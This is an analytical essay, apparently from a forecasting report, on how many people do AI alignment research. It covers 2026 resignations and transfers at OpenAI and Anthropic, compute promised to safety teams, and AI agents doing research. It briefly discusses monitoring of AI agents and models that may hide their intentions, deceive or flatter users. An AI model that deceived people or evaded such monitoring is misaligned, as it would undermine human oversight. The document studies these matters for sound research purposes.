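Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon's announcement on X had over 115 million views within about a day, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. In it, Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any company shares would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss the warning as self-serving.

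Coxon's departure did not reduce the number of alignment researchers, because Coxon had worked on pretraining rather than safety. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes Coxon describing the previous three years as pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and research on it mostly makes models more capable.

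*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and added that the company had no plan yet. Another current employee also agreed. People can share a departing colleague's worries and still think the lab is the best place to work on them, so the number of worried employees is a poor guide for forecasting how many will leave.

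### Anthropic's transfers into safety work

The largest reported change in either direction is an increase at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing frontier AI development. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. They came mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning (a later stage, in which a model learns from rewards) and inference (running finished models). Anthropic was now moving more than 100 additional employees, including some of its senior technical team leaders.

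These people already worked at the company, and most had probably already worked in AI research. In the identity used for projections, however, an engineer who moves from inference to full-time alignment research is an entrant to the field, just like a researcher who comes from a training programme. A forecaster who estimates entrants from the number of people who complete fellowships would miss the engineer.

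It is uncertain how many of the 100 will do alignment research, because the total also includes security, monitoring and safeguards. The rest of the announcement suggests security will take a large share. Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft, is replacing outside software with its own, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This work takes many engineers and does little to give a model the right goals. But Anthropic is also changing its training data and reinforcement learning tasks to improve alignment, and people from pretraining and reinforcement learning are well suited to that.

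If one in seven of the 100 did alignment research, the gain of about 14 people would match the fall in headcount that Kokotajlo described at OpenAI in 2024. If half did, the gain would be 50 people, more than the 40 FTEs that McAleese lists for all of Anthropic in 2025. If all of them did, this decision would supply about three quarters of the 130 FTEs that the plain projection adds to the whole field in 2026.

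Someone who has just arrived from inference will not immediately replace an experienced alignment researcher, so headcount initially overstates the gain. The moves may also be temporary. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* links them to the delay in training Anthropic's next model from November to January, and some of the staff could return to their old teams once training begins. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* repeats the figure of more than 100 but does not show how long the assignments will last. Only a later count could show whether the alignment workforce grew lastingly or just for a few months.

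### The size of OpenAI's safety staff

A list of departures leaves out how many people remain. The best public figure for OpenAI comes from Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined its board in August 2024. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI that about 200 people were working on safety at the company, according to a live report from the trial, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026).

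Kolter also described what the groups do. Safety systems works on guardrails and evaluations, and preparedness applies the company's framework for dangerous capabilities. The alignment team helps train models to act in line with human values, and model policy writes the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Other teams carry out investigations. Asked about Superalignment and AGI Readiness, Kolter said other teams were doing some of those two groups' research.

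Campbell, the former AGI Readiness employee, gave the jury a less favourable view. According to Piedmont Exedra, Campbell was one of three witnesses on the same day who suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. Campbell's criticism and Kolter's count can both be right, since a company can employ many safety staff and still give them too little influence.

As a board member, Kolter had an interest in how OpenAI looked in court, but the figure of 200 is plausible for a group whose work ranges from chatbot guardrails to misuse investigations. It is also consistent with Kokotajlo's figure of 16, because most of the 200 could be working on the safety of current products. OpenAI could have lost half of the smaller group while greatly increasing its safety staff overall.

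Public figures don't show whether it did increase them, because Kolter gave a total for only one date and no earlier figure uses the same definition. In April 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers to do safety and alignment work at the lab. The fellows add to the research done there, but their posts are temporary, so a count of permanent staff would leave them out.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

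The events in the table all happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind has also had departures. Mills mentions AI researchers, "particularly from Google", who resigned over safety after years of work, but gives no names or numbers. McAleese's two estimates for DeepMind still point to growth, although better counting could explain part of the rise.

Even less information is available about Meta and xAI. The Glass.ai search included xAI, but a single search cannot show whether a team has grown or shrunk. The absence of Meta and xAI from the table is not evidence that their teams have been stable. Reporters have followed OpenAI's safety teams closely since 2024, and a lab that attracts less attention could lose as large a share of its staff without any press coverage.

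OpenAI accounts for nearly all the closures, which limits how far a forecaster can generalise from them. Its trouble may come from its own leadership and commercial plans. Applying its 2024 loss rate to every lab would assume that Google DeepMind and Anthropic are as unstable as OpenAI was in its worst year. Anthropic has had one prominent safety resignation and a very large transfer of staff into the company, which does not support that assumption.

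### Resignations make news and ordinary hiring does not

Coxon's post is an extreme example of a general bias toward noticing departures more than hires. A resignation has a named person, a date and often a warning about the future, while a new hire usually gets at most a line on a staff page. McAleese's estimate for Anthropic grew by 25 people between 2022 and 2025, which is more than the whole Superalignment team, but they were hired one at a time, so there was no single event for reporters to cover.

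Suppose, for example, that a lab starts the year with 60 alignment researchers, hires 30 and loses 15. Journalists write about five of the people who left, who were senior or had criticised the company, and about none of the new hires. Someone who follows the news would think the team had shrunk by at least five, when it had grown to 75.

Press coverage also tends to combine separate events into one story. In February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers who built safety guardrails at the leading labs had publicly quit within a single week. After Heidecke's exit in July, Gizmodo compared safety leadership at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band whose drummers keep dying. Its timeline put Leike, Vallone and Achiam in a single sequence, although they had done very different jobs. Gizmodo acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI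 was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster.

Such timelines are useful for showing how often leadership changes but much less useful for estimating headcount, since a closure that transfers seven people and the loss of half a research group each appear as one entry.

The bias can also make staffing look better than it is. A company has good reason to publicise an increase in safety work, and Amodei's announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Companies have no similar reason to announce that they have moved alignment researchers to product work or left their posts empty. The fall from 30 to 16 at OpenAI became public because a former employee gave an interview, and similar falls elsewhere may have gone unreported.

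Most ordinary departures also go unreported. The reported exits from OpenAI's safety and related roles between January and early October 2026 total seven: Achiam, Bakalar, Heidecke, Robinson and the three dismissed researchers. Even if all seven belonged to Kolter's group of 200, that is 3.5 percent of it. Few technology companies lose so few of their staff in nine months, so the true number of leavers was probably much higher, with most of the unreported ones being junior people whose exits drew no interest outside the company.

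Forecasters cannot calculate a normal turnover rate by counting news stories. They need two counts of the same team, made under the same definition, and the number of people who joined in between. Kokotajlo's estimate comes closest to meeting these requirements, but it covers one group at one lab in an unusually bad year and does not separate departures from any new hires.

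## What a departure takes away from alignment research

A count of departures from one team shows how many people left, but not what they did next. Ten resignations from OpenAI could reduce the field by ten researchers or by none. A projection of the whole workforce should fall only when someone stops doing alignment research altogether (a field loss), and a departure from a lab (a lab loss) is often not a field loss.

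### Where people go

OpenAI lost a team leader when Jan Leike resigned, but he stayed in the field. According to *Jan Leike OpenAI Anthropic AI safety research*, he went to Anthropic to work on supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors, training strong models with the help of weaker ones, and automating alignment research. This work is close to the purpose of Superalignment, his team at OpenAI.

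Andrea Vallone's move to Anthropic is harder to classify. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that Vallone founded OpenAI's Model Policy team and spent the last year there working on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental health problems. Under a strict definition, Vallone probably would not have counted as an alignment researcher in that role. Vallone now reports to Leike on Anthropic's alignment team, so OpenAI lost a member of its safety staff while the number of alignment researchers may have risen by one.

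People also move from Anthropic to OpenAI. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had been on a safety team at Anthropic, as head of preparedness. In *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, Tang (2026) took the hire as a sign that the large technology companies are competing for talent.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, left and went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Because he worked on governance, his departure shouldn't much change a count of alignment researchers. A technical researcher who leaves the labs remains in the field if they do alignment research at a nonprofit, but not if they campaign full-time.

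Lilian Weng, formerly OpenAI's head of safety systems, is the clearest candidate for a loss to the field. She joined Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. A job at a company that builds its own models may include some safety work, but a forecaster should subtract the person from the workforce unless safety is most of the job.

Reassignment is the hardest kind of departure to check from outside. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports that when OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, a spokesperson said the staff were doing similar work elsewhere in the company but could not say where. If a lab moves an alignment researcher to product work, the field loses that person even though nobody has resigned and the company's headcount hasn't changed.

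### The people who left OpenAI in 2024

Goldman named ten people, besides Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI by August 2024. One way to find out where they work now is to check the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. More than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed it, according to Fortune (2026). akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on 28 July, when it had 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. The list gives nearly everyone's employer but only a few people's teams.

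| Person | Latest known position | Alignment research now? |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Anthropic, alignment team | Yes |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Anthropic, member of technical staff | Probably |
| Steven Bills | Anthropic, member of technical staff | Probably |
| Todor Markov | Anthropic, member of technical staff | Probably |
| John Schulman | Thinking Machines, chief scientist | Probably not as the main job |
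| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence in 2024 | Unknown |
| Collin Burns | Briefly chosen to lead a US government AI centre in 2026 | Unknown |
| Jeffrey Wu | Not among the named signatories | Unknown |
| Jonathan Uesato | Not among the named signatories | Unknown |
| Yuri Burda | Not among the named signatories | Unknown |

Only Leike is certainly still doing alignment research, so the confirmed share is one in ten. Kirchner, Bills and Markov are likely doing related work, because they worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and now work for a lab with a large alignment programme, although "member of technical staff" could describe almost any engineer. Including them brings the share to four in ten, and also including everyone marked unknown brings it to nine in ten. A forecaster who needs a single figure could count half of the unknowns and get 65 percent, but the evidence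 doesn't favour that figure over 50 or 80 percent.

OpenAI lost ten people, but the alignment field lost between one and nine. Even nine would slightly overstate the lost research time, because Sutskever was also running research for the whole company as chief scientist.

The ten are a biased sample of people who leave safety teams. A reporter could name them because they were fairly well known, and well-known researchers find it easier to get another job in the field. The signatory list is also biased, because the organisers collected signatures from employees of AI companies. It can show that someone moved to Anthropic but will usually omit anyone who went to a university or gave up research.

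Burns's career shows how quickly such a table goes out of date. A forecaster would have had to change Burns's entry at least three times within two years. After OpenAI, Burns worked at Anthropic, and the US Commerce Department then chose Burns to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models for the government. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department replaced Burns during onboarding. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House removed Burns when it realised Burns had worked for Anthropic.

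Some affiliations on the July list are also out of date. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and David Robinson signed as OpenAI employees and Jacob Coxon as an Anthropic employee, but all five had left those companies by early October.

Some people who leave also come back. William Saunders had left OpenAI by August 2024, when he and Kokotajlo wrote to a California state senator to criticise the company's opposition to an AI safety bill. He signed the 2026 statement as an Anthropic employee. A forecaster who in 2024 counted him as a permanent loss to the field may well have been wrong.

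### What a constant headcount can hide

If all ten had gone straight into alignment research elsewhere, the field's headcount would be unchanged, but its research could still have suffered. Progress depends on effective alignment effort, which a move can reduce. This effort consists of people, weighted by skill and continuity, together with their computing power and AI assistance.

Most obviously, a departure interrupts work in progress. A researcher who changes labs usually leaves behind code, unpublished results and half-finished experiments that belong to the old employer. The new lab has different models and tools. The researcher's former colleagues have to drop the project or finish it without one of the people who designed it.

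Someone who leaves the labs altogether also loses access to unreleased models. This hardly affects research on today's public models, but it matters a good deal for anyone studying whether the newest systems hide their intentions, because an outsider can examine those systems only if a lab agrees. After the October dismissals, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, which would restore some access for the organisations it picks.

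Knowledge of how a company works is harder to replace than technical skill. Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its procedure for handling dangerous capabilities. In a resignation essay quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Robinson described being one of the company's longest-serving employees after three and a half years. When so few people have stayed that long, one departure can take away much of the company's memory of why it made earlier safety decisions. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and a successor would have to rebuild those working relationships.

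Influence over decisions is harder still to measure. Kokotajlo told Goldman that people focused on AGI safety at OpenAI were "being increasingly marginalized". Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave a similar account in a *New Yorker* profile, attributing the exits to "vibes" that clash with much of traditional AI safety work, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports. If safety staff had already lost their influence, their resignations took away less of it than the headlines implied. Leike probably has more influence at Anthropic than he could have had at OpenAI in 2024. A move can therefore increase effective effort, so forecasters shouldn't count every change of employer as a loss.

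### What happens to the colleagues of a lost researcher

Nobody has measured how much a departure slows alignment research. Economists have measured the effect in other fields, often by studying unexpected deaths, which are unrelated to the state of the team. Resignations are poor evidence because people tend to leave teams that are already in trouble, and that trouble could itself cause a later fall in output.

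Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. They identified 5,267 coauthors on the faculty of US medical schools and matched nearly all of them with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who had not died. The estimate compares two changes:

effect = change in output of the dead scientists' coauthors − change in output of the matched coauthors

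After a scientist's death, their coauthors' output, measured as publications weighted by the journal's citation rate, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The fall became statistically significant only three to four years after the death, and it remained when the researchers excluded papers written with the dead scientist.

Azoulay and colleagues then looked for the cause. Coauthors did not suffer more if the dead scientist had sat on grant review panels, which counts against the idea that they had lost a well-connected patron. Close and recent collaborators did not suffer significantly more than occasional ones either. Coauthors working on the most similar topics suffered most, so the researchers concluded that coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas.

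Among inventors, the working relationship itself seems to matter more. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used US tax and patent records to follow the co-inventors of 4,714 people who died at 60 or younger. Eight years later, the co-inventors were earning 4 percent less than comparable inventors and had 15 percent fewer patents, weighted by citations. Pairs who had worked together extensively accounted for most of the effect. Coworkers at the same firm who had never shared a patent with the dead inventor showed no comparable decline, so general disruption at the company does not explain the effect. Jaravel and colleagues found that a partnership became more valuable as two people learned over several projects how to work together.

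Closing a team at a lab is more like a firm going bankrupt than a colleague dying, because the researchers are all still alive but may no longer work together. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, found that inventors who depended on teamwork produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer failed, while inventors who moved to a new firm together became more productive. At least four of the ten people Goldman named now work at Anthropic. If they still work with one another, the break-up of their old team may have done much less damage than ten separate departures would have.

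A departure can also benefit people outside the group. A larger study followed the collaborators and subfields of 452 eminent scientists who died early. Collaborators published less in those subfields, but everyone else published 8 percent more on average, and the new papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, according to SIOE, an economics society. Newcomers had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. This effect is probably weaker in alignment, a young field with few settled doctrines, but a senior exit does not necessarily slow research.

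### How far the comparison carries

These results give a rough idea of the loss in a bad case. If a senior alignment researcher with 15 colleagues on related topics leaves the field, and each colleague's output falls by 5 to 8 percent, the field loses the equivalent of another 0.75 to 1.2 researchers. The total loss of effort is then equivalent to about two researchers, although headcount falls by only one.

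This is too pessimistic for most lab departures. The scientists in the study by Azoulay and colleagues were exceptional, averaging 139 papers each, while many people who leave a safety team are junior. A researcher who changes employers also keeps having ideas, and former colleagues can read whatever the new lab publishes. The comparison fits joint projects better, because confidentiality can end a collaboration between researchers at competing companies almost as completely as a death.

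If the delay of three to four years seen in medicine carried over to alignment research, the departures of 2024 would not begin to affect the output of those who stayed until 2027 or 2028. But part of the delay in medicine comes from grants that last three to five years, and AI labs plan over much shorter periods. The effect could well arrive sooner in alignment research, though no one has measured how much sooner.

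When a senior researcher leaves the field, it seems reasonable to subtract a few percent of their colleagues' output, less if the researcher moves to another lab, and close to nothing if a group moves together. These adjustments are all small compared with the error in the headcount itself.

### Separate or merged safety teams

A reorganisation can reduce safety researchers' influence on a lab even if none of them leave. OpenAI moved Superalignment's researchers into its wider research organisation in 2024 and put all its safety teams under a research vice-president in July 2026. In a memo to staff, Mark Chen called for safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. On this view, a separate safety team sees a model too late, after the company has paid to train it and wants to release it.

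The argument has support outside OpenAI's management. After the 2024 merger, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating Superalignment from the other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them" dynamic. If model developers regard a safety team as an opponent, the team may find it hard to get its methods used in training.

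The Next Web reports that critics of the 2026 merger say a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product. Its manager is also responsible for producing better models and decides which objections to escalate. In 2024, The Information raised a related concern that OpenAI's then-new structure gave Altman more direct power. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board, but its only members were Altman and three other board members.

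Zico Kolter now chairs that committee, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at CAISI, joined it in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across OpenAI. If the committee is willing to stop a release, it matters less whom the safety teams report to. But it depends on those teams to tell it about problems, so it cannot fully replace their independence.

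The two sides are partly talking about different stages of the work. A merged team could have more influence on how OpenAI trains a model and less on whether the company releases it. Counting delayed launches would not settle the disagreement, because fewer delays could mean either that researchers were fixing problems earlier or that nobody was listening to them any more.

Better evidence would be a record, for each major model, of when safety staff first raised a serious problem, what they asked for and what the company did. OpenAI has not published one. If Chen is right, staff should raise problems earlier after July 2026, and outside testers should find fewer serious ones in finished models. If the critics are right, managers should overrule more requests for delay. A comparison with 2024 would be unreliable, because that year's merger followed the resignation of both Superalignment leaders,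 and either event could explain a later change.

The most useful fact for a workforce projection would be how merged staff spend their time. If 20 researchers who worked full-time on long-term alignment start spending half their time preparing for launches, the field loses 10 FTEs of alignment research, although all 20 would still appear on a list of safety staff.

### Fear of speaking up

Dismissals may also affect the work of those who remain. In their letter of 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni described former colleagues as "afraid to speak", according to The Indian Express (2026). Korbak had warned for months that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, and believes these warnings were the real reason for the dismissal. Balesni reported being told they had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang thought the lesson for remaining staff was that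 anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with such groups could be dismissed next.

OpenAI denies any link to safety concerns and says it has never dismissed anyone for raising them. It also says it encourages critical debate and will keep working closely with independent safety organisations.

Even a slight effect on the remaining staff could matter more than the three lost positions. Kolter put OpenAI's safety staff at about 200, so if fear reduced the useful output of the rest by 1.5 percent, the loss would equal another three people's work. Staff might, for example, share fewer results with outside evaluators or avoid research likely to produce an unwelcome finding. In 2024, Kokotajlo described a similar "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI.

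So far the evidence of fear comes from people who have left and are in dispute with the company, and the denial comes from the company. The July statement offers a partial baseline. It had 330 signatories from OpenAI, including Leo Gao, who wrote under his own name that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Signing may not have taken much courage, since Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed too. But if a similar statement appeared now and far more of OpenAI's signatories stayed anonymous, that would support the researchers' account. A drop in joint work with METR would also support it. OpenAI could show that there has been no drop by giving METR at least as much access to its next models as it gave in the summer.

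## Computing power promised to safety teams, and AI agents as researchers

An alignment team can lose much of its research capacity without losing any members, so headcount alone doesn't measure that capacity. Experiments on AI models need computing power, or compute, and a lab's managers can cut a team's share from one quarter to the next. Labs also do a growing part of their research with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and these agents need compute too.

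### The 20 percent pledge

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received anything close to that.

OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" compute. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused Superalignment's flex requests. They said Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn. The sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike had already written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling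 for compute".

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and the company then took him back. Ilya Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, which left the team without the one person influential enough to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true if the shortage began early and then got worse. The difference matters for forecasting because nobody could have predicted the boardroom fight, but a forecaster could have allowed for a company that habitually gives safety teams less than it promises.

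The team still got some research done. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Tech Brew, citing the *New Yorker* profile of Altman, reports that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. If that figure is a share of chips, the team's share of the company's computing capacity was even lower, because old chips do fewer calculations per hour.

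OpenAI later denied that it had promised the compute to Superalignment, saying in a 2024 letter that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that OpenAI was still keeping it. This is hard to reconcile with the original promise, which OpenAI made while introducing the team. The broader scope also makes the pledge nearly impossible for outsiders to check, because they would need to know how much compute every safety project at OpenAI used.

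### What the pledge was worth

OpenAI apparently never settled how to measure the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The words "secured to date" also tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's compute as OpenAI acquired more.

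Suppose OpenAI spread the pledge evenly, and its stock of compute grew 2.5-fold a year (an assumption, not a company figure). The team would get 5 percent of the July 2023 stock each year. Three years later the stock would be 2.5³, or about 15.6, times as large:

5% ÷ 15.6 ≈ 0.3% of the stock in July 2026

The next table applies the same growth rate to all three readings. Each figure is the team's share of OpenAI's compute at that date.

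| Reading of the pledge | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 stock every year | 20% | 8% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock every year | 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The assumed growth rate may well be too low. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chip use, finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world has. If compute tripled each year, spreading the promised share evenly over the period would give the team less than 0.2 percent by July 2026.

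By May 2024, when OpenAI closed the team, the even reading would have required about 2.3 percent of the company's compute at the time. The *New Yorker*'s 1 to 2 percent is below that but would satisfy the reading that leaves most of the compute to the fourth year. Nobody wrote down which reading was meant, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was already breaking its promise.

The ambiguity matters more for a forecast than the blame does. Someone who took the 2023 headline to mean that a fifth of OpenAI's compute would always go to this work would have expected about sixty times as much compute for it in July 2026 as under the even reading.

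### How a compute shortage reduces a team's work

A simple formula can combine people and compute into effective alignment effort:

E = L^a × C^(1−a)

Here L is the number of people and C their compute, each as a fraction of what the team expected to have. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much people matter relative to compute. With a = 0.5, a fully staffed team that gets a quarter of its expected compute does half the expected work:

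E = 1^0.5 × 0.25^0.5 = 0.5

At this value of a, losing three quarters of the compute reduces research as much as losing three quarters of the staff. Kahn reports that Superalignment had about 25 members when it closed, so a compute shortage of that size alone would have reduced its research as much as 19 departures.

Nobody knows the right value of a for alignment research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 in a similar formula for research in general, because labour is around 70 percent of US spending on research and development. With that value, the team in the example would do 66 percent of its expected work. AI labs probably spend a larger share of their research budgets on equipment than most companies do, which would favour a lower value. With a = 0.3, the team would do 38 percent of its expected work.

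The formula also affects the labs' share of the field's effective effort. If each of the labs' 85 FTEs in McAleese's count had four times as much compute as a researcher elsewhere, and a were 0.5, each would contribute twice as much effort. The labs would then account for 25 percent of effective effort (170 out of 689), compared with 14 percent of headcount. The fourfold advantage is invented, but a large difference is plausible and would make instability at the labs more important than their headcount suggests.

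### Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

In the formula above, extra people can always partly replace missing compute. Economists disagree about whether this holds for AI research. On one view, researchers who are short of compute can design better experiments and run them on small models. On the other, they eventually have to test an idea at full scale, however much thought they have put into it.

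Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general formula that allows for both possibilities:

E = (g × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−g) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight g takes the place of 1−a. The new term σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1, the formula reduces to the simpler one. People and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At σ = 0, the scarcer input alone determines how much work gets done.

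Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time, and the labs bought far more compute per employee, as expected if they can easily replace researchers with compute. The estimate was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

The second estimate suggests the opposite. Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments get more expensive as the models grow, even as each calculation gets cheaper. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

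The data are too weak to decide between the two. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

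How much effort a team loses when someone resigns depends heavily on which side of this disagreement is right. The next table shows a team that has a quarter of its expected compute and then loses a quarter of its staff, with people and compute weighted equally. Effort is a percentage of what the team would achieve with all its expected staff and compute.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with full staff | Effort after the departures | Fall |
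|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 58% | 47% | 18% |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 50% | 43% | 13% |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 25% | 25% | None |

If people and compute are perfect complements, the departures don't reduce the team's output, because the remaining staff can still use all the compute the team has. A forecaster who believes both that OpenAI gave Superalignment far too little compute and that alignment research depends on large experiments should therefore think the break-up did less damage than the team's reputation suggests, because the shortage had already caused most of the damage.

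Neither estimate was made for alignment research, where the need for compute varies widely. Theorists need little, but researchers testing whether the largest models hide their intentions have to run those models, often many times. The second estimate seems closer to the truth for them, though the actual value is probably not as extreme as zero.

### Safety's share of compute in 2026

The labs' recent figures are more precise than the 2023 pledge but still hard to compare. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs regularly publish how they divide their compute, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own. About 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The share was about 12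 percent for AI-driven research.

Anthropic calls the estimates conservative. When compute served safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. Both points suggest Anthropic puts more into safety than 6 percent implies, but the figure describes a single week.

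The 6 percent figure also cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's 20 percent, because it excludes the compute that Anthropic uses to serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a lab that spends 66 percent of all its compute on capabilities research. If Anthropic did the same, safety's 6 percent of research compute would be about 4 percent of the company's total.

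Mark Chen told *MIT Technology Review* in September that OpenAI had moved between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). This is OpenAI's latest figure, and it covers only the computing that was moved, not the total used for safety. It is larger than Anthropic's figure, but because it includes monitoring, it is a poor guide to how much alignment research OpenAI does.

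Monitoring means checking what AI systems do as they run. It may stop a dangerous action, but researchers don't learn from it alone how to build a system that wouldn't attempt one. It uses computing power continuously, and the amount grows with the activity a lab has to check. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI introduced in August for its riskiest work. The system adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers, a figure unrelated to the 2023 pledge.

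Monitoring could easily account for all of Chen's figure. The overhead would be 5 percent of OpenAI's total compute if the system covered work that used a quarter of that compute, and 10 percent if it covered work that used half. Chen said that OpenAI now monitors all its training runs, so coverage on that scale is possible. In that case, alignment researchers might have gained no compute.

It is similarly unclear what Anthropic's 6 percent covers. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary says the compute goes to "safety monitoring", while the other reports call it safety work. Anthropic says it checks every action its research agents take before they carry it out. This must use a fair amount of compute, and the news reports don't make clear which category the checking falls into.

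Better records could settle such questions. Dean and Larsen want each company to log every job its chips run, with the hours used and the purpose, and to publish totals. They think their basic method would be too easy to cheat if governments used it to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. That may be accurate enough to detect a lab secretly training a large model, but it would be rather imprecise for measuring a safety share that is itself only about 6 percent.

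AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a legal minimum, for example 25 percent of a lab's compute for safety work that outsiders can inspect. Such a rule would at least protect a team from losing its compute at the next quarterly review.

For now, forecasters should treat compute as a separate source of uncertainty that probably changes faster than headcount. OpenAI made Chen's shift within a few months, whereas hiring enough experienced researchers to have a comparable effect would take much longer.

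### AI agents that do alignment research

AI agents further weaken the link between headcount and effort because they do work that researchers used to do. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

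These figures cover all AI research, most of which aims at stronger models. The best evidence that agents can do alignment research is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026). Agents at Anthropic reduced all ten of the measurable failures they worked on in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

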